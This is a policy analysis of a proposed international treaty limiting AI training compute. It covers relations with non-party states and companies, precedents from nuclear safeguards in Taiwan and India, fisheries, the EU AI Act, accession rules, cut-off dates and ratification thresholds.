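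Because of this omission, nobody has the job of concluding the inspection arrangement that Scher and colleagues propose for Taiwan. They also note that the Council's recommendations could go on to the Security Council, as happens with chemical weapons. The draft lets parties appeal to the Security Council but does not require the technical body to report to it. Oddly, the head of the technical body may share detailed information from model reviews with the public if this may be necessary to reduce the risk of extinction, but the draft has no provision for sharing it in confidence with a single non-party government.

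Observers would also have very little to observe under the MIRI draft. The IAEA and the OPCW each hold a yearly conference of all members, while the draft has only a council of two governments, a technical staff and a review conference every three years.

| | IAEA | OPCW | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who concludes agreements | Board of Governors | Executive Council | Nobody named |
| Who approves them | General Conference, by simple majority | Conference, by consensus or two-thirds | No rule |
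| With whom | The UN and organisations with related work | States and international organisations | No rule |
| Can one member block them? | No | No | Either Council member could block a Council decision |
| Reports to the Security Council | Required for non-compliance | Required in grave and urgent cases | Parties may appeal; no duty on the technical body |
| Meeting of all members | Yearly | Yearly | Every three years |

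### An illustrative clause

The following illustrative text shows one way to fill the gap. It is not part of the MIRI draft, and its numbers are only examples.

> **Relations with non-Parties and other organisations (illustration)**
>
> The coalition may make agreements with non-Party States, other authorities that control AI chips, and international organisations. The Director-General negotiates each agreement, and the Executive Council approves or refuses it within 60 days and publishes its reasons. No agreement may relax a limit in Article IV or restrict a Party's rights under Article XII. Before accepting confidential information from an outsider, the Technical Body states in writing who will receive it. If the Director-General has credible evidence that anyone is preparing an unauthorised training run above 10^26 FLOP, he or she informs the UN Security Council, and no member of the Executive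 Council may veto this report. Once the coalition has ten Parties, it holds an open meeting every year. Any non-Party State may observe, and a qualified organisation may observe unless one third of all Parties object. Observers may speak and submit papers but may not vote. Observers, and advisers on Party delegations, declare who pays them and any financial interest in AI. The Technical Body publishes these declarations and papers.

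Paragraph 2 shows how little a treaty body can promise. A non-party with many chips might most want an assurance that nobody will attack its data centres. But under Article XII of the MIRI draft, any party may decide to take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and military strikes, and the Council reviews them for compliance. The technical body can't give away a right that belongs to each party, so the non-party would have to get that assurance from the governments capable of attacking it.

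The clause is weakest on secrecy, because Article X obliges the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If India let the technical body examine a military data centre to show that it was harmless, whatever the body learned would go to China. Under paragraph 3, India would be warned of this and would then probably refuse. Changing Article X would solve the problem, but the two founders want the rule because neither trusts a filter.

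Under a relationship agreement, another organisation that India trusted could examine the site, keep the details to itself and tell the technical body only whether the chips were running a forbidden calculation. The technical body would then have no secrets to pass on. But the United States and China would have to trust a result they could not check themselves. They might do so for a site with 1,000 chips, but would be unlikely to for one with 100,000.

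Reports to the Security Council carry a similar risk, since fifteen governments would read them and one of those governments might be running the suspected project. The Director-General would have to send conclusions without saying how the members had found the site.

**Vetoes.** Paragraph 1 gives the United States and China each a veto over agreements. China could use it to block an arrangement with Taiwan, and the clause would only require it to do so publicly and within 60 days. Requiring a two-thirds vote of all parties instead would remove the veto. Great powers might accept this, since both countries belong to the IAEA and the OPCW, where other members can outvote them. But those bodies do not decide who may see where the two countries' most advanced computers are. It seems more realistic to keep the veto where secrets are at stake and remove it elsewhere, so the clause does not let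 either country alone keep an observer out of the open meeting. With ten parties, four would have to object to exclude an organisation, and nobody could exclude a state.

Under paragraph 4, the founders cannot veto a warning. They could still veto any action in the Security Council, where both are permanent members, but they could not stop the other thirteen governments from learning of the danger. The founders may find this paragraph the hardest to accept, since the warning could concern one of them.

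**Capture by lobbyists.** Chip makers and AI developers would have a lot of money at stake in every change to the limits, and they could afford to send people to every meeting. At the 2023 climate conference in Dubai, the campaign coalition Kick Big Polluters Out counted about 2,450 people with links to the fossil fuel industry. A campaign group has reasons to count generously, and their presence does not prove that they changed the outcome. But some of them came on government delegations, where rules for observers do not apply to them, so paragraph 6 also covers advisers to the parties.

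Disclosure may not be enough. The parties to the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty also try to keep the industry out altogether. In 2014 they refused observer status to Interpol, the international police organisation, which had accepted money from the cigarette company Philip Morris International. The parties to a compute treaty could not easily do the same, because inspectors need what AI and chip companies know about their hardware. They could hear the companies as technical witnesses, on questions set by the technical body, and keep them out of the sessions where governments discuss the limits. Smaller parties would still be at a disadvantage if they had no experts to judge what the companies told them.

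## Getting commitments from states, territories and companies that do not join

A government that cannot or will not join an agreement to limit compute may still accept some of its terms. It might open its chip factories to inspectors, put some of its data centres under supervision, or keep to the training cap without a vote. Members must then decide how much to give in return. Nuclear inspectors, fisheries commissions and the European Union have all made bargains of this kind, which differ mainly in how much of the outsider's activity they cover.

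### Taiwan's nuclear safeguards

Scher and colleagues propose handling Taiwan's chip industry the way the IAEA handles Taiwan's nuclear plants. They describe Taiwan as a non-party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty that follows the treaty anyway. That matches the UN's current list of parties, but it leaves out that the government in Taipei, officially the Republic of China, ratified the treaty in 1970, when it still held China's seat at the United Nations. In October 1971, *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758 (XXVI)* gave the seat to the People's Republic and expelled Taipei's representatives. Beijing wrote in September 1972 that it would examine the treaties China had made before 1949, according to a United Nations document. It regarded everything Taipei had ratified in China's name from 1949 on as void, and in 1992 it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty itself.

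Whether Taiwan is a party therefore depends on whose view one takes. In a 2014 message to Congress, the White House said that Taiwan's political status prevents it from formally acceding to such treaties, but the United States regards it as bound by this one. The important point for the AI proposal is that Taiwan took on its nuclear duties as a recognised government, not as an outsider, and kept them after it lost recognition.

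The three-way agreement dates from the same weeks. Taipei, Washington and the IAEA signed it on 6 December 1971, and the text is in the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972). Taipei promised not to use anything on an agreed list for a military purpose, and the IAEA promised to check. The list works as follows:

1. The two governments tell the IAEA about each American shipment, normally within two weeks of its arrival.
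2. The IAEA has 30 days to add the items to the list or to say that it cannot inspect them.
3. Any plutonium that a listed reactor produces counts as listed from the moment it exists.
4. Listed items may go to a third country only if acceptable inspections will continue there.
5. The United States suspends its own right to inspect while an item is on the list. If the IAEA can no longer do the job, the item comes off the list and the American right revives.

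Any of the three can end the agreement with six months' notice, but inspections of plutonium already produced continue.

That same December, the IAEA's Board recognised Beijing and excluded Taipei, but the inspections in Taiwan continued. Ecobescu (1972), a Romanian deputy foreign minister, recorded the agency's reasons in *Control by the International Atomic Energy Agency in Taiwan*: it had made its agreements before the exclusion, it could inspect non-members, nobody had decided to stop, and Canada, which supplied equipment to Taiwan, required the inspections. Beijing wanted all contact to end. Documents listed in the University of Maryland's Digital Archive show that Canada's embassy raised the need for inspections with the Chinese foreign ministry that November.

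When the United States broke off formal relations with Taiwan in 1979, an American law kept the agreement in force. Taiwan accepted wider inspections in 1998 through an exchange of letters, according to its Nuclear Safety Commission. The agreement that the White House sent to Congress in 2014 is between two nominally private offices, which sign for "the authorities" they represent. It bars Taiwan from enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, the two routes to bomb material. In return, the American side promises to do what is feasible to maintain the supply of nuclear fuel. The IAEA's 2025 count of states with safeguards agreements adds Taiwan in a footnote as "And Taiwan, China".

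The arrangement has lasted 55 years, but inspections alone did not keep Taiwan from working on a bomb. A separate IAEA agreement, *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement* (1969), covered Taiwan's Canadian-built research reactor, which could make plutonium. In 1976 Taiwan promised the United States that it would give up reprocessing, but it secretly continued weapons research. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear official who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States. The United States was then able to make Taiwan shut the reactor down because Taiwan depended on the United States for fuel and defence.

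### Inspecting a chip-making territory

Much of the 1971 text would carry over to chips. The list would cover Taiwan's advanced chip plants, its packaging plants and its stocks of finished AI chips. The plutonium rule would add each new AI chip to the list, with its serial number, as it left the production line, and chips could leave Taiwan only for a data centre under inspection. If the treaty's technical body had to withdraw its inspectors for political reasons, the United States would regain its right to inspect the plants.

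Taiwan would want to keep making chips, but the MIRI draft's own rules would make this difficult. The draft reserves both chips and chip-making for parties, and members must presume that any sale of chip-making equipment to a non-party is forbidden. Taiwan's factories need lithography machines from the Netherlands and memory chips from South Korea. If those countries joined and Taiwan remained a non-party, each delivery would need special permission, which China could veto through its seat on the Executive Council. The nuclear model as MIRI presents it would therefore give Taiwan a party's duties without a party's access to supplies. Adding one sentence to the draft could fix this by treating a territory as a party under the chip and equipment rules if all its chip plants are under inspection.

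Beijing's agreement is harder to predict. It had no seat at the IAEA when the three sides signed in 1971, but under the MIRI draft it would help run the treaty from the start. Because China considers Taiwan part of its territory, it would also see itself as promising to prevent forbidden training there, which it has no means of doing. Still, China joined the IAEA in 1984 and has tolerated inspections in Taiwan since. It also has more reason than most to want Taiwan's chips counted. It would probably insist on a name for Taiwan that does not suggest a state, and on access to the inspection results.

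The main obstacle may be access to Taiwan's chip plants. Under the draft, Washington and Beijing would each verify compliance themselves, and a later annex would set out how to monitor chip plants. Taipei is unlikely to accept methods that would expose its most valuable industrial secrets to China. Inspectors could report only how many chips each plant made and where they went, but China would then have to trust a count that its own officials had not made.

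American leverage over Taiwan also looks different from the nuclear case, when Taiwan needed foreign fuel. The world now needs Taiwan's chips, so Taiwan could reasonably ask for more in return this time. But Washington could probably enforce an agreement again, because Taiwan still relies on American arms and its chip makers rely on foreign machines and design software.

### Inspecting some of a state's facilities

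India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet all three admit IAEA inspectors. Their agreements cover only named facilities and materials, often because a foreign supplier made inspection a condition of the sale. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026) lists 11 power reactors, three fuel plants and two storage sites in India; seven power reactors, two research reactors and a storage site in Pakistan; and one research reactor in Israel. The agreements do not cover Israel's reactor at Dimona or Pakistan's at Khushab, which analysts link to the two countries' nuclear weapons.

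The inspectors' findings are correspondingly narrow. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that the items under safeguards in the three countries had stayed in peaceful use. For 75 parties to the treaty, it drew that conclusion about all nuclear material in the country. A clean report on India therefore does not rule out a large weapons programme near the inspected reactor.

Partial coverage does not necessarily grow, either. A United Nations (2025) background paper records that in 1988 the IAEA's General Conference was discussing inspection methods for the Middle East, pending Israel's acceptance of safeguards on all its facilities. Israel has still not accepted full coverage.

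### The exception for India

For many years, suppliers wanted more than this. A 1978 American law made inspection of all nuclear activities a condition of nuclear cooperation with states that the treaty does not recognise as nuclear powers (Congressional Research Service, 2014). In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal club of exporting countries, adopted a similar rule. India could buy very little under these rules, and around 2008 its reactors ran at about half their capacity for lack of uranium.

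In September 2008, at the urging of the United States, the group agreed by consensus to make an exception for India. India promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, place 14 of its 22 existing and planned reactors under safeguards, and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests. It also agreed to tighten its export controls and not to spread enrichment or reprocessing technology. In return, it could buy uranium and reactors abroad without giving up its weapons.

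Supporters argue that this brought India closer to the rules. Six of the 14 reactors would have been under safeguards anyway, but the other eight were newly covered. India has not tested a weapon since 1998. Its export control system can also block exports of unlisted goods that might be used in a weapons programme. In 2014 it brought into force an Additional Protocol, under which it gives the IAEA more information.

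Critics reply that India got the main benefit of membership and kept its nuclear weapons. The eight remaining reactors stayed closed to inspectors, as would any new reactor that India designated as military. Importing uranium for power stations also left India more domestic uranium for weapons. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace notes that India's Additional Protocol, unlike most others, does not give inspectors the right to visit further sites. Pakistan demanded the same exception and did not get it, but China still sold Pakistan more reactors, arguing that an old contract covered them.

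India was unlikely to join the treaty even without the exception. The treaty recognises as nuclear powers only states that tested a bomb before 1967, so India would have had to disarm to join, and no Indian government was going to do that. The greater danger was that other states would conclude they could hold out and eventually get a similar deal. No party has left the treaty since 2008 to seek one, which counts against the critics' worst fear, though Pakistan did conclude that great powers make exceptions for their friends. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has also not given India the membership it wants. In 2025 its members again failed to agree on admitting India.

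### A state with large data centres

A similar bargain over chips could go wrong faster, because computing work moves easily between data centres. Suppose the state with 20,000 H100s needs 12,000 of them for ordinary services such as running chatbots. The remaining 8,000 would take about two years to match the largest training run known in 2025. If members offered 12,000 new chips for a supervised data centre, on condition that nobody trains a large model there, the state could move its ordinary services to the new site and train on all 20,000 of its own chips. It would then match that run in under ten months. Inspectors would find no violation at the supervised site, because every chip there would be in permitted use.

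Members can avoid this by asking the state to put one of its existing chips under inspection for each new one they supply. The state would then have 24,000 supervised chips and 8,000 unsupervised ones. It could still train on the 8,000, but the deal would not have helped it do so, and in a crisis it could no longer switch all 20,000 of its original chips to training. This depends on knowing roughly how many chips the state has, which is difficult if it makes its own. If members cannot estimate the total, they would do better to rent the state computing time in their own data centres, where they can stop a forbidden run.

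The deal should also say what happens if inspections end. Under Taiwan's agreement, the supplier would then regain its own inspection rights, but a government holding the 12,000 chips might refuse to admit anyone. A mechanism that lets the supplier disable the chips remotely would be a better safeguard, though it still has to be made secure against tampering. Few governments would run a hospital or an army on chips that a foreign power could switch off, so this condition would limit how the state used them.

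### Cooperating non-parties in fisheries

Fisheries commissions require a cooperating non-party to accept all their conservation rules, not just inspections at chosen sites, and usually give it a limited share of the catch. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) requires applicants to write at least 90 days before the yearly meeting, hand over data on their catches and boats, and commit to the rules. Members review the status every year and can withdraw it. A cooperating non-party may attend meetings and speak but has no vote.

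The status is valuable because states that stay outside can lose access to fisheries and buyers. Under a 1995 UN agreement on fish stocks, only states that belong to a regional body or apply its rules may fish the stocks it manages. This rule binds only parties to the agreement, but ports and buyers can refuse undocumented tuna from anyone.

Taiwan, which attends ICCAT under the name Chinese Taipei, has been ICCAT's most important cooperating non-party. ICCAT found that some Taiwanese boats had disguised where they caught bigeye tuna, and cut Taiwan's quota for 2006 to 4,600 tonnes, less than a third of the previous level. Taiwan scrapped more than a hundred boats and tightened its controls, and ICCAT later restored most of the quota. A treaty body can evidently discipline an outsider that values its quota and sells mainly to members, as Taiwan did to Japan.

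For some governments, the status has been a step towards joining. El Salvador and Curaçao held it before becoming full members of ICCAT in 2014. Others have kept it for years, and Taiwan has been unable to become a full member because ICCAT's founding treaty did not allow it.

Newer fisheries treaties solve that problem with the term "fishing entity", which lets Taiwan take part without anyone calling it a state. Under the treaty of the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission, a fishing entity can bind itself by a written instrument and then take part in decisions. China belongs to the same commission. This may be a better precedent for an AI treaty than nuclear safeguards, because Taiwan accepts all the rules, has a say in them and keeps its access. A compute treaty could use a similar term, such as "chip-making entity", although China has far more at stake in advanced chips than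 in fishing.

A state with large data centres could also become a cooperating non-party. It would keep to the training cap, declare its chip clusters as parties do and pay part of the inspection costs. In return, it would receive a yearly allowance of supervised chips and a seat without a vote. Its commitments would cover all its chips, which would close the loophole in the facility-by-facility deal.

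A yearly review is too slow, however. If the state broke its word the day after a review, its 20,000 chips could complete a training run as large as the largest of 2025 about ten weeks before the next review. Under the MIRI draft, parties update their chip registers every 90 days, and a cooperating non-party could renew its status on the same schedule. Even in 90 days, its chips could perform about 150 times the banned amount of training, so inspectors would have to watch them continuously, and the review would only settle what the state may have next. A fisheries commission can withhold next year's tuna quota, but chips already delivered keep working, so members should provide much of the allowance as rented computing time, which they can cut off.

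### Foreign companies and their representatives

A company cannot become a cooperating non-party, but it can accept duties as the price of entering a market. Under Article 54 of the European Union's AI Act, a provider outside the Union must appoint an authorised representative before it puts a general-purpose model on the European market. A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks, like those behind chatbots. The representative is a person or firm in the Union with a written mandate from the provider, and has four main duties:

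- check that the provider has drawn up the required technical documents and met its other obligations
- keep those documents for ten years after the model goes on sale
- give the European Commission's AI Office the information it asks for, with reasons
- cooperate with the authorities when they act on the model's risks

The representative must resign and tell the AI Office why if it has reason to think the provider is breaking its obligations. The provider gets access to a market of about 450 million people.

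The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and order a provider to restrict it or take it off the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are only a few months old, so there is little evidence yet of how hard the Commission will press a company with no office in Europe.

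Privacy law suggests that requiring foreign companies to appoint a representative in the European Union helps to reach those that want European customers, but that a company that does not want them has no need to appoint one. Authorities in France, Italy and Greece each fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it another €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview answered that it had no place of business or customers in the Union and called the Dutch decision unenforceable.

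The Act also exempts free and open-source models from this duty unless they pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A new open model of DeepSeek-V3's size would fall below that threshold and normally need no representative, although it would exceed the MIRI draft's cap. Members of a compute treaty would have to remove the exemption, at least for models above their cap.

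Suppose the company with 20,000 chips in the non-member state wants to sell its models in member countries. It could appoint a representative there to keep its chip inventory records, electricity bills and training logs and answer the technical body's questions. The company would also agree to let inspectors compare the logs with the machines. If it refused inspection, the representative would have to resign and members would close their markets. The threat of closure matters more than the fine, because a company with a turnover of €2 billion would be fined at most €60 million, while its chips would cost more than $600 million at 2025 prices.

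The home government could undo all of this by forbidding the company to admit inspectors or hand over its logs. The representative would then have no records to give members, who should treat the company as unsupervised. A representative for a Taiwanese chip maker would be more useful, because the company's sales records show where its chips went and the authorities in Taipei have reason to let it cooperate.

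### When a partial promise weakens the reason to join

Members could offer outsiders side deals that are better than membership. In the earlier example of ten states, four had joined, and a fifth got 12 by staying out and 5 by joining. Suppose that members also let one another buy chips, and that this access is worth 8 to each of them. The fifth state now gets 13 by joining, so it joins. But suppose members offer the same access to any state that opens a few data centres to inspectors. If opening them lowers the fifth state's payoff by 2, it gets 18 by staying out, so it does not join.

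| What the fifth state does | Its payoff | Extra safety for each member |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out, gets no chips | 12 | 0 |
| Joins | 13 | 3 |
| Opens some data centres, gets full access to chips | 18 | 0 |
| Opens some data centres, gets a quarter of the access | 12 | 0 |
| Keeps to the whole cap without joining, gets full access | 13 | 3 |

The damage comes from giving a state full access in return for partial inspections. If a state keeps to the whole cap, members are as safe as if it had joined, and they lose little by treating it like a party, apart from its share of the costs. Members can therefore be flexible about formal status as long as they insist on the whole cap. A state that accepts only partial inspections should receive benefits worth less than 3 to it, because otherwise it would gain at least as much from the side deal as from joining.

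These numbers apply to a state that would join if there were no side deal. If the state lost 20 instead of 10 by limiting its training, joining would be worth only 3 to it, and it would stay out whatever the side deal offered. India was in roughly this position in 2008. Taiwan differs because it cannot join as a state. With either kind of outsider, members can simply ask whether the inspections are worth more to them than the chips are to a programme they fear. Members will often have to guess whether a state would join, because a government that might join has a strong reason to claim that it never will.

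If one state gets a lenient side deal, others will ask for one too, and a current member may wonder why it has to meet every obligation in the treaty. Members could set an expiry date on each deal, publish its terms, and offer new deals only to states that had large data centres before the treaty began. That cutoff would stop states from building data centres in order to bargain with them, but it would also favour countries that already had many chips.

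Deals with companies can make their government more or less likely to join. Firms that can sell in member countries through a representative no longer need their government to join, so the government loses one of its strongest domestic reasons to do so. But firms that already keep to the cap would lose little if their government joined, and would gain if it then held their local rivals to the same limit.

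## Setting the terms for joining and for entry into force

A government that prefers membership to a side deal needs to know whether it may join, what it must accept and when its duties begin. Negotiators often copy these clauses from an older treaty. A treaty that limits compute needs more careful drafting, because a poor rule could bring it into force without the states that matter, or give governments a reason to buy chips before it takes effect.

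### Who may join

The simplest rule, used by the Chemical Weapons Convention, admits any state that accepts the text. All states could sign the convention before it entered into force, according to the U.S. Departments of State and Commerce's *Article XVIII*, and any other state may accede afterwards. A status record for the *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* of chemical weapons lists 165 signatories and 193 parties, so at least 28 states became parties without having signed, and none of them needed the approval of existing members.

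Under an equally open compute treaty, a state could join to get chips and leave once it had them. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. Their MIRI draft therefore allows parties to sell one another AI chips by default, but requires the whole Executive Council to consent to each sale of chip-making equipment after weighing the risk that the buyer will leave. These controls seem a better safeguard than keeping the state out, because a state that never joins accepts no inspections.

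The World Trade Organization (WTO) makes each applicant negotiate its terms of entry. Any state may apply, and so may any customs territory that runs its own trade policy. Members then question the applicant, and each can demand lower tariffs or other concessions. The rules allow admission by a two-thirds vote, but members normally wait for consensus. China negotiated for 15 years and Russia for 19. China's talks began under the WTO's predecessor, and it joined in December 2001 on some terms that the founders had never accepted. For 12 years, for example, other members could restrict surges in imports of Chinese goods under an easier test than usual.

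A compute treaty could not wait that long, since even a joint American and Chinese pause might gain only a couple of years before the next developer caught up. Individual bargaining would also let any member hold up a rival's entry. But the WTO's treatment of Taiwan is a useful model. Taiwan joined three weeks after China as a "separate customs territory", which gave it full membership without anyone having to call it a state.

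*The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) lets a country join without gaining the right to take part in decisions. Any member of the United Nations may accede, but any other state needs an invitation approved by all the parties that have this right. The twelve countries that negotiated the treaty hold the right permanently, even if they do little in Antarctica. A country that accedes later holds it only while it conducts "substantial research activity there" (University of Oslo, *The Antarctic Treaty*, Article IX). A research station or an expedition can be enough. *Parties*, from the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, lists 46 countries that have acceded since 1959, 17 of which have gained the right to take part in decisions.

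A compute treaty could not copy that test directly, because giving decision rights to the states most active in AI would give governments a reason to build data centres. It could instead give those rights to states that supply inspectors, pay a set share of the costs or control exports of chip-making machines. Open membership with earned decision rights looks like the best of these models for a compute limit, as long as the treaty sets out the test in advance and the founders cannot change it when a new state is about to pass.

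### Letting the European Union join

Earlier sections showed that the European Union could not join either AI draft as written. The drafters could allow it to join by changing a few words, but they would then have to decide who votes, who is responsible for a breach and how to count the Union's ratification.

Environmental treaties have standard rules for admitting organisations such as the European Union. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer lets a "regional economic integration organisation" join, alone or together with its members. If both join, they decide among themselves who is responsible for which duties, and the organisation must declare which subjects it has authority over. It can cast one vote for each of its members in the treaty, but only if those members do not vote themselves, so the Union and its 27 countries can cast at most 27 votes between them.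 The Union's ratification also does not count towards entry into force in addition to those of its members. Under the Council of Europe's AI convention, by contrast, the Union's ratification counts towards the five required.

A compute treaty would probably need both the European Union and its member states to join. The Union sets common rules on exporting goods with military uses, but national governments issue the licences, and the Netherlands has added its own controls on chip-making machines. If only the Union joined, a Dutch licence or a French military data centre might fall outside the Union's powers. The Netherlands could join without the Union, but it would have to keep its promises within European trade law. The treaty should make the Union and the country concerned jointly responsible, so that neither could blame the other for a secret cluster, unless they have declared in advance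 which of them answers for a duty.

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets European Union countries meet their consumption limits jointly, so one country may exceed its own limit if the others stay far enough below theirs. The same arrangement would work for a limit on how many chips a group of states may own, but not for a cap on the size of a training run, because a run of 10^26 FLOP in one country is no safer if the other 26 train nothing.

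### Equal duties and extra time

Equal duties are easy to defend when a model is equally dangerous wherever it is trained, but new members may need different amounts of time to comply. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that used little of the controlled chemicals ten extra years. A few more years of chemical emissions do limited damage, whereas ten more years of unrestricted training could defeat the purpose of a compute treaty. Even in 90 days, a state with 20,000 H100s could exceed the cap many times over, so the cap should apply from the first day of membership.

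Counting and moving chips is different, because small clusters are hard to find. The 120-day deadline in Article V of the MIRI draft covers every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. But under the plan in an appendix, authorities would have clusters above 10,000 under monitoring on day 1, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100 and the rest within two years. A party that followed the appendix would be in breach of the article from day 121. The treaty should adopt the appendix's schedule, which puts the most dangerous clusters first and gives governments more time to find the small ones.

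The deadline also works badly for states that join late. It runs from the date "the Agreement" enters into force, so a state that joined three years later would, on a literal reading, have missed it before becoming a party. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which gave parties ten years to destroy their weapons, addresses this problem by requiring states that join after that period to destroy theirs as soon as possible, in an order that the Executive Council sets. A compute treaty could simply count each state's deadline from the day the treaty takes effect for that state.

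A framework convention would let states accept general duties first and more detailed ones later, through protocols. Scholefield and colleagues describe an argument by Villalobos and Maas for this type of treaty. A hesitant government could join the framework, declare its data centres and leave the training cap to a protocol. That would widen membership quickly, but members should not give such a government a full member's access to chips until it accepts the cap. Villalobos and Maas also recommend listing the likely protocols at the start, with timelines for negotiating them, so that states do not stop at the framework.

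### Why a cut-off date should lie in the past

**Grandfathering** lets those who already have something keep it when a new rule forbids it to others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best-known case in arms control. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, which first tested in October 1964. All other parties may not have nuclear weapons.

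The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, eighteen months after the test cut-off for nuclear-weapon states, so no government could qualify by rushing a test once it saw the final text. The cut-off also created a permanent grievance, above all for India, which first tested in 1974.

Suppose negotiators announced today that a treaty would be signed in eighteen months, and that each state could keep the chips it held on that day but would need permission to buy more. Before then, a state with 20,000 H100s could buy another 80,000 for about $2.5 billion at 2025 prices. With 100,000 chips, it could match the largest training run known in 2025 in 58 days instead of nearly ten months. Its rivals would have the same incentive to stockpile, so inspectors would start with more chips to watch and less time to react if a member broke the rules.

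Something similar has happened with refrigerants. The 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol based the limits for China and most other developing countries largely on their use of certain gases in 2020 to 2022. Chinese producers reportedly expanded output and sold at a loss in those years to gain market share, which would earn them larger quotas later. The original protocol, which governments agreed in September 1987, avoided this incentive for industrialised countries by basing their limits on consumption in 1986.

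The MIRI draft has no chip quota, but its rules could still reward countries for stockpiling chips before the treaty starts. Parties keep all the chips they declare, however recently they bought them, and the Executive Council may later limit how many new ones the world produces each year, which would make existing chips more valuable. A quota based on holdings at a past date would remove most of the advantage of rushing to buy. Scher and colleagues note that sales records from the previous few years should show who bought chips, which makes such a quota feasible. The records would miss smuggled chips, however, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China alone. Using a past date would also lock in today's very unequal shares, so it should be a temporary starting point, with a rule for revising quotas.

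The same problem arises with models, and the draft's incentive is stronger for them. The draft caps further training of models that already exist when it takes effect, but owners can keep the original models unless they amount to superintelligence. A company that completed a run of 10^27 FLOP a week before the treaty started could keep the resulting model, even though its training used a thousand times the compute limit.

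Miotti's stricter approach requires parties to prohibit the possession and use of systems above the 10^24 limit, as well as their development, so a company would gain nothing by finishing early. But governments would have to shut down dozens of existing models, and many people would already have copies of the open ones. A compromise would be to let owners keep models finished before a past date, such as the day before negotiations became public, and require them to hand over later ones for sealed storage. The treaty should use the same date for states that join afterwards, or a government could stay out, train an enormous model, then join and keep it.

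### How many ratifications, and whose

Many treaties take effect once a set number of states have ratified them. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications. Under *Article XXI* (U.S. Departments of State and Commerce), it would take effect 180 days after the 65th, but no sooner than two years after it opened for signature. It opened in January 1993, Hungary supplied the 65th ratification in late 1996, and the treaty took effect on 29 April 1997 with 87 parties. The approaching date probably helped persuade the United States and China, which both ratified four days before the treaty took effect. Because the rule counted states regardless of their stockpiles, the treaty could take effect without Russia, which had the largest declared stockpile of chemical weapons and did not ratify until that November.

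The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. These states took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Thirty years later, the treaty is still not in force. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India had objected during the negotiations to a rule that made the treaty depend on its consent. States that have ratified can hold conferences to encourage the rest, but they cannot remove a state from the list.

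The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has done some good even though it is not in force. Its preparatory organisation runs a worldwide network that detects nuclear explosions, and since 1998 only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear bomb. But the organisation cannot carry out on-site inspections until the treaty enters into force. Such a delay would do more harm to a compute limit, which depends on inspectors inside data centres.

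A third method, used in the Montreal Protocol, sets a threshold for the members' combined share of the problem. The protocol needed 11 ratifications by states or organisations that together accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986, so no small country could block it alone by refusing to join. It entered into force on 1 January 1989, the earliest date the text allowed, and by then its parties accounted for roughly four-fifths of consumption.

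A share rule still gives a veto to any state with a large enough share. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, needed ratification by industrialised countries with 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had 36 percent and Russia 17 percent. When the United States refused to ratify, the treaty could not enter into force without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the WTO. Drafters therefore have to work out which combinations of states can bring the treaty into force and which can block it.

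### A worked example with AI chips

No government publishes a full count of AI chips by country. In Epoch AI's data from early 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power of known AI supercomputers and China had about 15 percent. These shares are more than a year old, and the data covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, but no better public breakdown is readily available. Suppose the European Union and the rest of the world have 5 percent each, and the treaty enters into force when its parties together hold a set share of computing power.

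| Share needed | Can it start without the US? | Without China? | Are the US and China enough by themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | No | Yes, with the US alone | Yes |
| 80% | No | Yes, if the US joins with either the EU or all the others | Yes |
| 88% | No | No | Yes |
| 95% | No | No | No, they also need the EU or all the others |

The Montreal Protocol's two-thirds threshold would be a poor choice for an AI treaty. The United States could ratify with ten countries that had no chips, and the treaty would enter into force without the country's main competitor. Only a threshold above 85 percent would require both countries to ratify, and one above 90 percent would require others as well. To require just those two, the drafters would have to set the threshold within a range of five percentage points, using estimates that could easily be wrong by more than that.

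If the count found 10 million H100-equivalents worldwide but missed another million in China, China's real share would be 23 percent instead of 15. Under an 80 percent rule, the treaty could then start without China, because everyone else would appear to hold 85 percent while really holding 77. The 88 percent rule would still work, since the United States and China would together hold 91 percent. But if other countries built enough data centres to double their capacity from 5 to 10 percent of the current total, the combined share of the United States and China would fall to about 86 percent of the new total, and some of those other countries would gain a veto.

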